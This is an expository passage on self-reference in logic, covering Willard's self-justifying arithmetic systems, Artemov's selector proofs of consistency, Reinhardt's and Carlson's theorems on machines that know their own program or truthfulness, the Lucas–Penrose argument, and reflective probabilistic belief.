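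Addition can introduce larger numbers, but each use of its axiom at most doubles the largest number so far. Every constant in the proof is below √y, because it has to be written out within the proof. The proof also has room for fewer than ⅓ · log₂ y uses of the addition axiom. The numbers on the branch therefore stay below y^(1/3) · y^(1/2) = y^(5/6), which is less than y.

The tableau starts with the true sentence 0 ≠ 1. From there we can always follow a branch whose sentences are true of the numbers below y, except for the addition axiom and its immediate consequences, which cannot supply the contradiction. This branch never contains both a sentence and its negation, so y does not code a complete tableau proof after all. IS(PA) is therefore consistent. The machine has S as an axiom and does not go through this argument itself, which leaves open whether it knows that it is consistent.

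If multiplication were total, a proof could square numbers instead of doubling them. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2048, while ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. A proof could then introduce numbers larger than its own code, and S might be false of them. This shows only that the consistency argument fails, but Willard also proved that IS(PA) becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that multiplication is total.

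The machine can accept some substitutes for multiplication. Floating-point multiplication, which computers use, rounds its results, so squaring a number does not double its length. Willard reports that a self-justifying machine can prove that an unlimited version of this operation is total. It can also accept a form of exact multiplication that returns the product in two separate parts.

### Ordinary proofs

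For S to cover ordinary proofs, the machine must give up the totality of addition and even of successor. It still has a constant for each natural number, so it can prove that 7 has a successor, but it cannot prove that every number has one.

The consistency argument is shorter this time. Suppose p is the smallest code of an ordinary proof of 0 = 1, and consider the finite system of numbers from 0 to p − 1. All constants in the proof are in this system, because a proof's code is larger than any constant in it. The functions, applied to numbers in the system, always give numbers in the system, so the axioms other than S are true in it. S is also true in it, because no number below p codes a proof of 0 = 1. The rules of logic preserve truth, so 0 = 1 would be true in the system, which is impossible.

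The argument would fail if the machine had the axiom that every number has a successor, because p − 1 has no successor in the finite system. According to Willard, adding this axiom would make the machine inconsistent.

### The theorems that set the boundary

The table shows whether a consistent machine of Willard's kind can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

| Operations the machine proves total | For tableau proofs | For ordinary proofs |
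|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| successor | yes | no (Solovay) |
| successor and addition | yes | no (Solovay) |
| successor, addition and multiplication | no (Willard, after Adamowicz and Zbierski) | no (Pudlák) |

Pudlák's theorem is the second incompleteness theorem for machines that include Q. In 1994 Solovay privately told Willard about a stronger version, which also uses methods of Edward Nelson, Wilkie and Paris. Willard (2018) lists the conditions for this version in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*. The machine must prove that every number has a successor, that 0 is not a successor, and that different numbers have different successors. Its relations for addition and multiplication must obey the usual laws, such as associativity, but neither operation has to be total. If such a machine is consistent, it cannot prove that it has no ordinary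 proof of 0 = 1. Solovay never published the theorem, but Buss and Ignjatović, Hájek, and Švejdar later explored similar results.

Solovay's proof recovers the missing growth with definable cuts. Let J contain every x for which x + u exists for all u. J contains 0 and is closed under successor. It is also closed under addition, because if x and y are in J, then y + u exists for any u, and so does x + (y + u), which equals (x + y) + u. Solovay's shortening technique then gives a smaller cut with enough growth for Gödel's argument, as it does in Q. An ordinary proof can use these facts as lemmas any number of times, so it can reach very large numbers in a few steps.

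This shortcut requires modus ponens, which tableaux lack. Zofia Adamowicz and Zbierski took the first step toward a corresponding limit for tableaux. They showed that IΔ₀ with an added axiom for growth like that of # cannot prove its own consistency even for Herbrand proofs, which also lack modus ponens. Willard extended their result to tableaux and to weaker machines in which multiplication is total.

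The 2013 paper also considers two proof methods that lie between tableaux and ordinary proofs. Tab-1 can reuse a theorem as a lemma if its unbounded quantifiers are all "for all" or all "there is". Tab-2 also allows lemmas that change once from one kind of quantifier to the other. A machine with total addition can prove its own consistency for Tab-1 but not for Tab-2.

The boundary for multiplication has an exception. Herbrand proofs can be exponentially longer than tableaux, as Leszek Kołodziejczyk pointed out to Willard. Willard used this difference to find machines that prove their own Herbrand consistency and prove that multiplication is total. Totality has to be a theorem and not an axiom, because Herbrand proofs can use only axioms as intermediate steps. These machines still cannot prove their own consistency for tableaux.

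### Trust about numbers of reasonable size

A machine that believes in its own consistency trusts itself about ⊥. Willard's machines do not meet the derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem does not directly limit their trust in themselves about other sentences. But Willard proved that a similar limit holds even if successor is not total. If a consistent machine has all the theorems that IS(PA) takes from PA, there is at least one p of the form "every number passes this check" for which it cannot prove "if I prove p, then p". The proof applies the conceited reasoner's argument to the machine's own Gödel sentence.

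The tangibility reflection principle is a weaker form of trust: if I prove p, then p is true of all numbers of reasonable size. Let pˣ be the sentence p with each unlimited "for every number" changed to "for every number up to x". The principle is then

∀x ((Prov(⌜p⌝) ∧ Tangible(x)) → pˣ).

A number x is tangible if some sufficiently larger number exists. In ISREF(A), Willard's machine for ordinary proofs, this means there is a v with x < v − 1. In ISλ(A), which has total addition and uses tableaux, there must be a v larger than xᵏ for some fixed k. Both machines have stronger axioms in place of S and can use them to prove the principle for every p.

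Suppose p is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. ISλ(A) believes that if it proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true of all even numbers up to any tangible x. It can prove that 1000, or any other particular number, is tangible, but it cannot prove that every number is tangible. If it could prove that multiplication is total, it could prove this too, and the principle would then give "if I prove p, then p" without any limit on size, which would make the machine inconsistent.

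ISREF(A) proves that if y codes a proof of p, then p is true of all numbers up to y − 1. No consistent machine of this kind can prove this for every p if the bound is raised by just one, to y. The Gödel sentence, "no number codes a proof of this sentence", shows why. If y were the smallest code of a proof of it, the sentence would be true of all numbers up to y − 1 and false of y.

If p has the form "some number passes this check", it contains no unlimited "for every", so pˣ is the same as p. The machine therefore proves "if I prove p, then p" for every such p, including those it does not prove. When p is ⊥, this means the machine proves its own consistency. PA cannot do this, because by Löb's theorem it proves "if I prove p, then p" only when it already proves p.

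Willard offers the principle as a partial answer to why people bother to reason if no ordinary axiom system can assume its own consistency. He suggests that we may assume only that our conclusions hold for numbers of reasonable size. This is doubtful as an account of people, since most people who trust their own reasoning also believe that any two numbers have a product. Willard admits that the machines are awkward, but argues that practical problems do not require numbers such as 2^(2¹⁰⁰), which has more than 10³⁰ binary digits.

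### Consistency up to a given length

PA cannot adopt S, but it can prove limited versions of its own consistency. Let Con(m) be the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 of length at most m. If PA is consistent, it can prove Con(m) for each particular m by checking every sequence of symbols up to that length. The number of sequences grows exponentially with m, so this method is impractical even for m = 1000.

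Pudlák showed in 1986 that PA has proofs of Con(m) that are much shorter than a search through all possible proofs for a short contradiction. Grobner (2026) reports in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the length of these proofs is at most a polynomial in m, and that the same is true of ZF, the standard theory of sets.

However, the proof of Con(m) may be longer than m, in which case Con(m) does not cover it. PA also cannot combine its infinitely many theorems Con(1), Con(2) and so on into a proof that Con(m) is true for every m, because that would prove PA's own consistency.

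### Artemov's selector proofs

The logician Sergei Artemov sees consistency as an infinite series of sentences: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. PA proves each of them by a finite check, and Artemov argues that it does not need to combine them. He first proposed this treatment of consistency in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he adds that for David Hilbert a consistency proof consisted of an operation that takes any derivation and yields a proof that the derivation contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the operation always works.

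A selector proof has the same two parts. For a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, it consists of:

- a selector s, which is a program that computes from n the code of a proof of F(n) in PA
- a verifier v, which is a single proof in PA that s(x) codes a proof of F(x) for every x

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) argues that mathematicians already use such proofs without naming them. For example, PA cannot state in one sentence that complete induction works for every formula, but it can prove that a certain method turns any formula into a proof of complete induction for that formula.

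For consistency, the selector takes a derivation d and measures the complexity of its formulas. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for each level of complexity it can define truth for sentences up to that level. PA can then prove that every line of d is true in this restricted sense. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, d does not end with 0 = 1. The selector constructs this proof mechanically from d, and PA can prove that the construction always succeeds.

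This does not contradict Gödel's theorem. The verifier proves that for every x, PA proves F(x). To prove the usual consistency statement, "for every x, F(x)", PA would have to infer F(x) from "PA proves F(x)" for all x at once. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot make this inference in general. It can make it for any particular number n, because it can check the proof that s computes.

### Is it a proof of consistency?

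Artemov has not proved the usual consistency statement, ¬□⊥, but he argues that it is too strong. Since PA cannot prove it, there are number systems in which all the axioms of PA are true and ¬□⊥ is false. In such a system, some object appears to code a proof of 0 = 1, but it is not one of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it does not correspond to any real derivation. In his view, consistency concerns only real derivations, so a faithful statement of it need not exclude these objects.

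The reply is mistaken because what a sentence means is different from what PA can prove about it. On the account used here, "for every x" refers to the ordinary numbers, so ¬□⊥ is true exactly when PA is consistent. The other number systems explain why PA cannot prove the sentence, but they do not change its meaning. The same argument would apply to every true sentence of the form "every number passes this check" that PA cannot prove, since PA proves each of its instances too.

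Grobner identifies a different problem, which is that a selector for the series can be trivial. Given x, a trivial selector first checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out this check as a proof that it does not. If x does, the selector can extend the coded proof to one of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", because everything follows from a contradiction. Even EA can prove that this selector always works. So every theory that includes EA and has a recognisable list of axioms has a selector and a verifier for its own consistency series, even if it is inconsistent.

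Artemov distinguishes proving the sentences in the series from proving consistency. A consistency proof must begin with an ordinary mathematical argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction, and this argument would fail for an inconsistent theory. Formalizing it in PA then shows that it uses nothing beyond PA. Grobner accepts the distinction and gives a less trivial selector that works for both PA and ZF. It collects the finitely many axioms that the derivation d uses and finds a proof, in the theory itself, that these axioms are consistent.

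The distinction rules out the trivial selector only by adding a requirement that neither the selector nor the verifier expresses. The mathematical argument can convince someone who already accepts PA's axioms, including induction for formulas of every complexity, but someone who doubts them learns only that PA supports its own consistency, which an inconsistent theory would also do.

Lev Beklemishev asked which proofs of consistency Gödel's theorem does rule out. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) answers that it rules out compact ones, in which every proof the selector produces uses axioms from the same finite part of PA. PA can prove that each of its finite parts is trustworthy, so a compact selector proof would give a proof of ¬□⊥. Artemov's selector avoids this because it needs more and more of PA's induction axioms as the formulas in d become more complex.

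Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, studies how selector proofs relate to relative consistency results, which have the form "if one theory is consistent, so is another". Suppose PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory T. If some x coded a proof of 0 = 1 in T, PA would prove that it does. By the selector proof, PA would also prove that x does not code such a proof, so PA would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then T is consistent".

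When T is PA, this is the tautology "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". When T is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥, PA has no selector proof of T's consistency, because T could then prove its own consistency. Gadsby credits Kurahashi and Sinclaire with an observation that sets a firm upper limit on Artemov's program, but also finds infinitely many sound extensions of PA whose consistency has a selector proof in PA.

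## Knowing one's own program or knowing that one is truthful

Willard's machines contain a sentence that describes their own axioms, so they have some information about their own program. In June 1972, at a meeting devoted to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a machine that completely knows its own program would be paradoxical. The logician Hao Wang reported the question, and Horsten (2005) quotes it at the start of *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*.

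A machine can contain its own program without paradox, since a program can print its own code. PA can also prove many things about the program that lists PA's theorems. Gödel's question is harder because the machine must also know that its own program lists exactly what it knows.

### Arithmetic with a knowledge operator

Stewart Shapiro developed epistemic arithmetic, a theory for studying such questions, and William Reinhardt independently arrived at a very similar one. Epistemic arithmetic adds the operator K to the language of PA, allows induction for formulas that contain K, and gives K the principles of S4. Horsten reports that John Myhill showed that all of its axioms are true if K means "this theory proves".

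Alexander uses the simpler language in which each K(p) is a new atomic sentence. A knowing machine, in his sense, knows the truths of logic and the axioms of PA, reasons by modus ponens, knows that it does these things, and is truthful (sound), though it need not know that it is truthful. The three schemas below, each of which covers every sentence p, clarify this distinction.

| In words | Schema |
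|---|---|
| "I know only truths" | K(p) → p |
| "I know that I know only truths" | K(K(p) → p) |
| "I know that my knowledge is W_e" | K(K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e) |

Alexander points out that when logicians used to say that a knowing machine cannot know its own program, they tacitly required the machine to know that it meets all the conditions, including truthfulness. In S4, the rule of Necessitation imposes the same requirement, because it puts a K in front of every axiom, including K(p) → p.

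### Reinhardt's theorem

Reinhardt proved in 1986 that no knowing machine satisfies both the second and the third schema. Alexander gives a short proof. Suppose a machine did satisfy both. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence U that is true if and only if program e does not list it. The machine can then reason as follows:

| Line | The machine knows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U ↔ ⌜U⌝ ∉ W_e | diagonal lemma |
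| 2 | K(U) ↔ ⌜U⌝ ∈ W_e | it knows its program |
| 3 | K(U) ↔ ¬U | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K(U) → U | it knows that it is truthful |
| 5 | U | lines 3 and 4 |

Line 5 follows because if U were false, the machine would know U by line 3, and U would then be true by line 4. So the machine knows U, and since it is truthful, U is true. But line 3 is also true, and it implies that if the machine knows U, then U is false.

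This is Montague's argument again. It works here even though K is an operator, because a machine that knows its own program can replace K(U) with an arithmetical formula about the code of U. Knowing its program therefore gives the machine back the self-reference that making K an operator was meant to exclude.

The proof uses the machine's trust in itself only for the sentence U, so weakening that trust for other sentences would not block the proof.

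### A machine that knows it is truthful

It is fairly easy to write down axioms for a machine that trusts itself. Let Σ consist of the axioms of PA and the conditions for a knowing machine, including K(p) → p for every p. The machine lists everything that follows from Σ. We still have to prove that the list contains only truths when K(p) means "p follows from Σ".

A direct proof would be circular, because to check that K(p) → p is true for every p, we would need to know that everything Σ proves is true, and K(p) → p is itself part of Σ. Alexander, simplifying arguments by Shapiro and Timothy Carlson, avoids the circle by first giving K a stricter meaning, in which K(p) means that p follows from Σ and is true.

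This definition is not circular, because p is shorter than K(p). For instance, we first settle whether 0 = 0 is true, then K(0 = 0), then K(K(0 = 0)). Under the stricter meaning, K(p) → p holds by definition, and the other axioms of Σ are easy to check. For example, if p → q and p both follow from Σ and are true, then q also follows from Σ and is true.

So all the axioms of Σ are true, and so is everything that follows from them. The requirement that p be true therefore makes no difference, and K(p) just means that p follows from Σ. Since a program can list the consequences of Σ, this is a machine. It knows K(p) → p for every p because each of these sentences is an axiom.

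When p is ⊥, the machine knows ¬K(⊥), which means "I am consistent". As with Whittle's machines, Gödel's second theorem prevents it from knowing the coded version, ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), so it cannot know that K and Prov agree.

### A machine that knows its own program

The other machine needs an axiom containing the machine's own program number. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem makes this possible, even though changing the number in the axiom changes the program and therefore the program's number. The theorem states that for every computable function f from program numbers to program numbers, there is a number e such that programs e and f(e) list the same set: W_e = W_f(e).

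The standard proof is short:

1. For each x, let g(x) be the number of the program "Run program x on the input x; if it returns a number y, list whatever program y lists." We can write this program down without running it, so g is computable.
2. Let m be the number of a program that takes x and returns f(g(x)).
3. Let e be g(m). Program e runs program m on the input m, which returns f(g(m)), and this is f(e). Program e then lists whatever program f(e) lists.

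For example, if f(x) is the number of a program that lists only x, the theorem gives a program that lists only its own number.

For each n, let Σ(n) contain the axioms of PA, the conditions for a knowing machine other than truthfulness (K(p) → p), the sentences K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_n for every p, and the statement that the machine knows these sentences. Let f(n) be the number of a program that lists the consequences of Σ(n). By the recursion theorem, there is an e for which W_e is the set of consequences of Σ(e).

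Now let K(p) mean "p follows from Σ(e)". The sentences K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e are then true by the choice of e, and Alexander checks that the remaining axioms are also true. Everything the machine lists is therefore true, so the machine is truthful. It also knows that it is program e, so the idea Gödel asked about is not paradoxical.

We show that the machine is truthful only at the end, and we do so from outside the machine. If we had included K(p) → p among the axioms, the recursion theorem would still have given us a program with its own number in its axioms. But by Reinhardt's theorem these axioms would be inconsistent, so the program would list every sentence.

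### How little the second machine trusts itself

Alexander also builds this machine in full epistemic arithmetic, where it knows K(p) → K(K(p)) as well. Its knowledge then satisfies counterparts of all three derivability conditions. Since it knows its program, the diagonal lemma gives, for any p, a sentence L that the machine knows to be equivalent to K(L) → p. Löb's proof then works with K in place of □, so the machine knows "if I know p, then p" only when it already knows p, and it does not know that it is consistent.

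Aldini, Fano and Graziani describe what looks like an exception, a special case in which a machine knows both its own code and its truthfulness. Aldini (2015) gives the derivation, which we can restate in terms of lists. Let e be the number of a program that lists every x for which the machine knows that program x lists its own number. If the machine knows this about e, it knows that for every x,

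K(x ∈ W_x) ↔ x ∈ W_e.

Replacing x with e gives K(e ∈ W_e) ↔ e ∈ W_e, so the machine trusts itself about the sentence e ∈ W_e. But this sentence is a version of Henkin's, because it is true exactly when the machine knows it. By Löb's theorem, Alexander's machine knows the sentence outright, so it is not an exception.

### Whether Q is enough

Alexander assumes PA, but neither half of his argument uses induction. The proof of Reinhardt's theorem uses arithmetic only for the diagonal lemma, which Q proves. The two constructions only require the axioms of arithmetic to be true of the ordinary numbers, and the axioms of Q are. We need the recursion theorem to find e, but the machine does not have to prove it. Q can therefore replace PA throughout, so a truthful machine with the seven axioms of Q can know that it is truthful or know its program, but not both.

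As far as anyone has shown, Q cannot prove that its own provability predicate respects modus ponens. The second machine, which knows Q and its own program, can prove the corresponding principle about itself. It has the principle for K as an axiom and can transfer it to W_e, so it knows that if program e lists A → B and A, program e also lists B.

Reinhardt's theorem does not need the axioms of Q either. In full epistemic arithmetic, K also applies to formulas with variables, such as x ∉ W_x, and self-knowledge covers these formulas too. Let e be the number of a program that lists every x for which the machine knows x ∉ W_x. If the machine knows this about e, replacing x with e gives K(e ∉ W_e) ↔ e ∈ W_e. The sentence e ∉ W_e can then replace U in the proof, without any axiom of arithmetic.

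In the simpler language, where K applies only to sentences, the machine can use the axioms of Q without believing them. Write Q for the conjunction of its seven axioms. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence V such that

Q → (V ↔ ⌜Q → V⌝ ∉ W_e)

is a truth of logic, which the machine therefore knows. Suppose it also knows its program and its truthfulness. It can argue that if Q holds and V is false, then it knows Q → V, so Q → V is true and V is true after all. The machine therefore knows Q → V. But Q really is true of the ordinary numbers, so V is true, which means that program e does not list Q → V and the machine does not know it. This trick requires a finite set of axioms, so it works for Q but would not work directly for PA.

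The conflict does disappear if we weaken the machine's logic. Consider a machine that reasons only by propositional logic. For all sentences p and q, its axioms are:

- K(p), if p is a tautology of propositional logic
- K(p → q) → (K(p) → K(q))
- K(p) → p
- K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e

The recursion theorem gives an e for which W_e is exactly the set of consequences of these axioms. To show that the axioms are true, we can give both K(p) and ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e the stricter meaning from the first machine, counting each as true if p follows from the axioms and is true. All other atomic and quantified sentences keep their ordinary truth values. The definition is not circular, because the numeral ⌜p⌝ contains more symbols than p does. All the axioms are true on this reading, and so are their consequences in propositional logic. As before, the requirement that p be true therefore makes no difference, and both sentences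 have their ordinary meanings.

This machine is truthful, knows that it is truthful and knows its program. The sentence U causes no trouble, because it refers to its own code through a quantifier. Propositional logic treats a quantified sentence as a single unit, so the machine does not know that U is equivalent to ⌜U⌝ ∉ W_e.

| What a truthful machine knows besides facts about itself | Can it know that it is truthful? | Can it know its program? | Can it know both? |
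|---|---|---|---|
| propositional logic | yes | yes | yes |
| predicate logic, no arithmetic | yes | yes | no |
| predicate logic and Q | yes | yes | no |
| predicate logic and PA | yes | yes | no |

### Knowing that one is some machine

A machine that knows it is truthful might still know that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which one. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) gives Reinhardt's names for three claims about an ideal mind. The weak mechanistic thesis is that some program lists exactly what the mind knows. The strong thesis is that the mind knows it is some machine (K∃e), and the super strong thesis is that it knows which machine it is (∃eK).

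Reinhardt's theorem rules out the super strong version for a truthful mind that knows it is truthful. He conjectured that the strong version is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, and Carlson proved this in 2000. In the formal version the machine knows, for each formula φ(x),

∃e∀x (K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ W_e).

For example, if φ(x) is "x is a sum of two primes", the machine knows that some program lists exactly the numbers it knows to be sums of two primes. The schema deals with one formula at a time, and e may be different for each. A single sentence about everything the machine knows would require a truth predicate.

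Most of the work in Carlson's proof concerns truthfulness, as *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) points out. Alexander's *Self-referential theories* (2020) shows that knowledge of being some machine is compatible with a wide range of other axioms. The stricter meaning of K used above does not help when this knowledge is combined with knowledge of one's own truthfulness, because K(φ(x)) would then depend on whether φ(x) is true, and we could not assume that any program lists the numbers x for which φ(x) is true.

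Carlson instead divided knowledge into stages and numbered them with ordinals. The ordinals extend the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω · 2 and ω · ω. Much further along is ε₀, the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. Induction works along the ordinals because every descending sequence of them is finite.

*Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2018) explains that the proof replaces K with operators K^α, which mean "known after stage α". The knowledge at each stage comes from axioms that mention only earlier stages. We can therefore use the machine's truthfulness at earlier stages to prove that it is truthful at each stage, without circular reasoning.

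The real machine has only one K, so we must remove the stages again. Any proof is finite, so it mentions only finitely many stages. Carlson's results about the structure of the ordinals let us replace the later stages in a proof with earlier ones that form the same pattern. The axioms apply equally to stages with the same pattern, so the result is still a proof. So, for sentences that mention only stages before ε₀, the machine knows nothing more at stage ε₀ · 2 than at stage ε₀. The same holds at every further multiple of ε₀. At these stages we can erase the ordinals without changing what is true.

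The whole argument uses induction up to ε₀ · ω. Alexander found a more elementary proof that needs induction only up to ω · ω, but it applies to a machine that knows less about itself. This machine lacks the principle K(p) → K(K(p)), and its knowledge that it reasons by modus ponens from p → q and p to q is limited to cases where K is nested no more deeply in p than in q. Its knowledge of its own truthfulness is unrestricted.

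Horsten doubts that Carlson's theorem settles the philosophical question. Like Perlis, he wants a predicate for generalising about sentences, and Montague's argument then yields a contradiction for any ideal mind, whether or not it is a machine. This is a fair complaint about the formal language, but it does not favour the view that the mind is not a machine.

### Machines that know each other's programs

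The conflict concerns a machine's knowledge of itself, so a machine may be able to know both the program and the truthfulness of another. Alexander studies infinite families of truthful machines arranged in an order that a program can list. The order is well-founded if there is no endless descent from one machine to a lower one. For every such order he builds two families:

| Family | Whose program does each machine know? | Whose truthfulness does it know? |
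|---|---|---|
| First | every machine's, including its own | that of all lower machines |
| Second | that of all lower machines | its own and that of all lower machines |

In the second family each machine also knows that every machine in the family has some program.

The first family is built much like the single machine that knows its own program. One program lists what all the machines know, with a label for each machine, and the recursion theorem lets every machine's axioms contain the number of this program. Machines at the bottom of the order make no claims about truthfulness. Each higher machine claims truthfulness only for lower ones, so we can prove that all the machines are truthful by working up from the bottom. The result holds whether or not the machines have the axioms of PA.

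Both constructions fail for orders with an infinite descending sequence if the machines can express statements about computable ordinals and know some basic facts about them. Without this vocabulary, such families exist for some orders with an infinite descending sequence, although the proof does not produce an example.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) defines a machine's level as the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every ordinal for which the machine knows a program. A program can stand for an ordinal by printing programs for smaller ones. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, one that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that prints such a program for every natural number stands for ω.

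Suppose machine A knows machine B's program and knows that B is truthful. A can write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is truthful, it knows that this new program also stands for an ordinal, which is larger than any that B can name. A can also name the next ordinal, so its level is higher than B's. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so there is no endless chain of machines in which each knows the program and truthfulness of the next. This result also matters for agents that want to trust their successors.

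The same reasoning gives another proof of Reinhardt's theorem. If A and B were the same machine, its level would be higher than its own level. Alexander's language for this argument has no symbols for successor, addition or multiplication, and he stresses that the result does not rely on Gödel's diagonal method. The argument requires the machine to know how programs stand for ordinals.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

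The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* states its basic form. Suppose a program lists the mathematical sentences I accept, including the axioms of PA. Then there is a true Gödel sentence that does not follow from them. But I can see that this sentence is true by going through Gödel's reasoning, so it is one of the sentences I accept, which is a contradiction.

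But to see that the sentence is true, I must know both which program lists what I accept and that what it lists is consistent. Reinhardt's theorem shows that an ideal truthful mind that knows it is truthful cannot identify its own program. By Carlson's theorem, such a mind could still know that it has one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had suggested this possibility in 1967. Lucas objected that it is incoherent to believe that I am some program while being able to show, for each program, that I am not that one. But as Horsten replies, I am only unable to prove that I am a given program, which does not mean I can prove that I am not. Penrose conceded that the possibility is consistent but thought it very unlikely, since mathematical proofs are built from obvious steps. Horsten answers that we might know a program for everything we treat as an axiom and still not know that all of it is true,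 which is roughly the situation of Alexander's second machine. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) uses the theorems of Reinhardt and Carlson to show that a system with apparently all the assumptions of Lucas and of Penrose's first argument contains no proof that the mind is not a machine. The argument therefore fails, but its failure is not evidence that the mind is a machine.

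## Beliefs in degrees about one's own beliefs and proofs

Every machine so far either lists a sentence or leaves it out. PA lists neither "PA is consistent" nor "PA is inconsistent", so it leaves the question open. A believer with degrees of belief gives every sentence a probability between 0 and 1, so it can have beliefs about sentences that its axioms don't settle, including sentences about its own beliefs.

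Let P(φ) denote the probability of φ. P is coherent if it gives truths of logic probability 1 and contradictions probability 0, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes a random process that corresponds to any coherent P. The process goes through all sentences in a fixed order. Whenever the sentences chosen so far leave φ open, it adds either φ or ¬φ, choosing φ with its probability under P conditional on the earlier choices. This produces a theory that proves or refutes every sentence, and P(φ) is the probability that the theory contains φ.

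### Certainty about open intervals

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a coherent believer can have correct beliefs about its own probabilities. They worked on the question at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

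To state the question, we add a symbol for P to the language. P(φ) is still the probability itself, while P(⌜φ⌝) is the believer's own term for it. The reflection condition then covers every sentence φ, including those that contain the new symbol, and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

In other words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the believer is certain that it does.

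The inequalities have to be strict because of sentences like "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", from *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result. The diagonal lemma gives a formal version W, which is equivalent to P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3. A contradiction follows if the believer knows its own probabilities exactly. If P(W) were below 0.3, the believer would be certain of this and hence of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were 0.3 or more, the believer would be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0.

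The reflection condition still rules out every value except 0.3. If P(W) were 0.2, for example, the believer would be certain that P(⌜W⌝) lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and W would again have probability 1. But if P(W) is exactly 0.3, every open interval around it contains numbers on both sides of 0.3. The believer is certain that P(⌜W⌝) lies in each of these intervals, however narrow, but it does not know whether the value is below 0.3. It gives this a probability of 30%, which matches P(W), as required.

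W is false, since P(W) is not below 0.3. The believer mistakenly leaves open that P(⌜W⌝) is below 0.3 by an amount smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. This is possible because the axioms also hold in number systems with extra numbers, which is also why Q cannot exclude a false proof of ⊥.

Conversely, the condition implies that if the believer gives positive probability to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in some open interval that does not overlap this range, and the believer would be certain that P(⌜φ⌝) lies in that interval instead.

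### Why the believer exists but no program computes it

The proof starts with any coherent P′ that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of a theory T, such as PA. P′ may be wrong about its own probabilities. Let R(P′) be the set of all true statements of the form "P′(φ) lies strictly between a and b", written with the new symbol. We look for a coherent P that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of T and to every statement in R(P′). At least one exists, because we can take a model of T and interpret the new symbol as P′. There may be many, and any weighted average of two of them also qualifies.

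So each P′ has a set of believers that describe it correctly. We need a P that belongs to its own set, because it would describe itself correctly. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if the space of believers is compact and convex, each set is nonempty and convex, and the sets vary continuously with P′. Continuity here means that if P₁ describes P′₁ correctly, P₂ describes P′₂ correctly, and so on, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first sequence describes the limit of the second correctly.

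This last requirement holds because the intervals are open. If the limit of P′₁(φ), P′₂(φ), … lies strictly between a and b, then all the values from some point on do too. The corresponding believers are certain of this, and so is their limit. The requirement would fail for statements of exact values, because 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001, … converge to 0.5 although none of them equals 0.5.

Kakutani's theorem gives no way to compute the fixed point, and in this case no program could compute it, so the believer of 2013 is not a formal machine. Suppose a program computed P to any desired accuracy. We could then go through all sentences φ one by one, choosing φ or ¬φ so that the conjunction of all choices so far has positive probability. This would give a program that settles every sentence of arithmetic consistently with T, which Gödel's first theorem rules out even when T is Q.

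It also cannot be certain that it meets the reflection condition. If it were, and knew it was coherent, it could use the argument above to conclude that P(⌜W⌝) is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0. This resembles a sound machine's inability to prove its own soundness.

*How to express self-referential probability* instead uses an approach based on Kripke's theories of truth. A paradoxical sentence may have only a range of probabilities, which in the extreme case runs from 0 to 1. This avoids the infinitesimal error, but not every sentence has a definite degree of belief.

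### A market in sentences

Coherence alone is too strong a requirement for a machine, because a coherent believer that is certain of the axioms is also certain of every theorem, however long its proof. A real reasoner can know exactly how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π and still be unsure whether it is a 7.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues study machines that revise their probabilities every day while a slow process supplies theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have supplied every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The machine's probabilities are prices in a market. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents on day n means Pₙ(φ) = 0.7.

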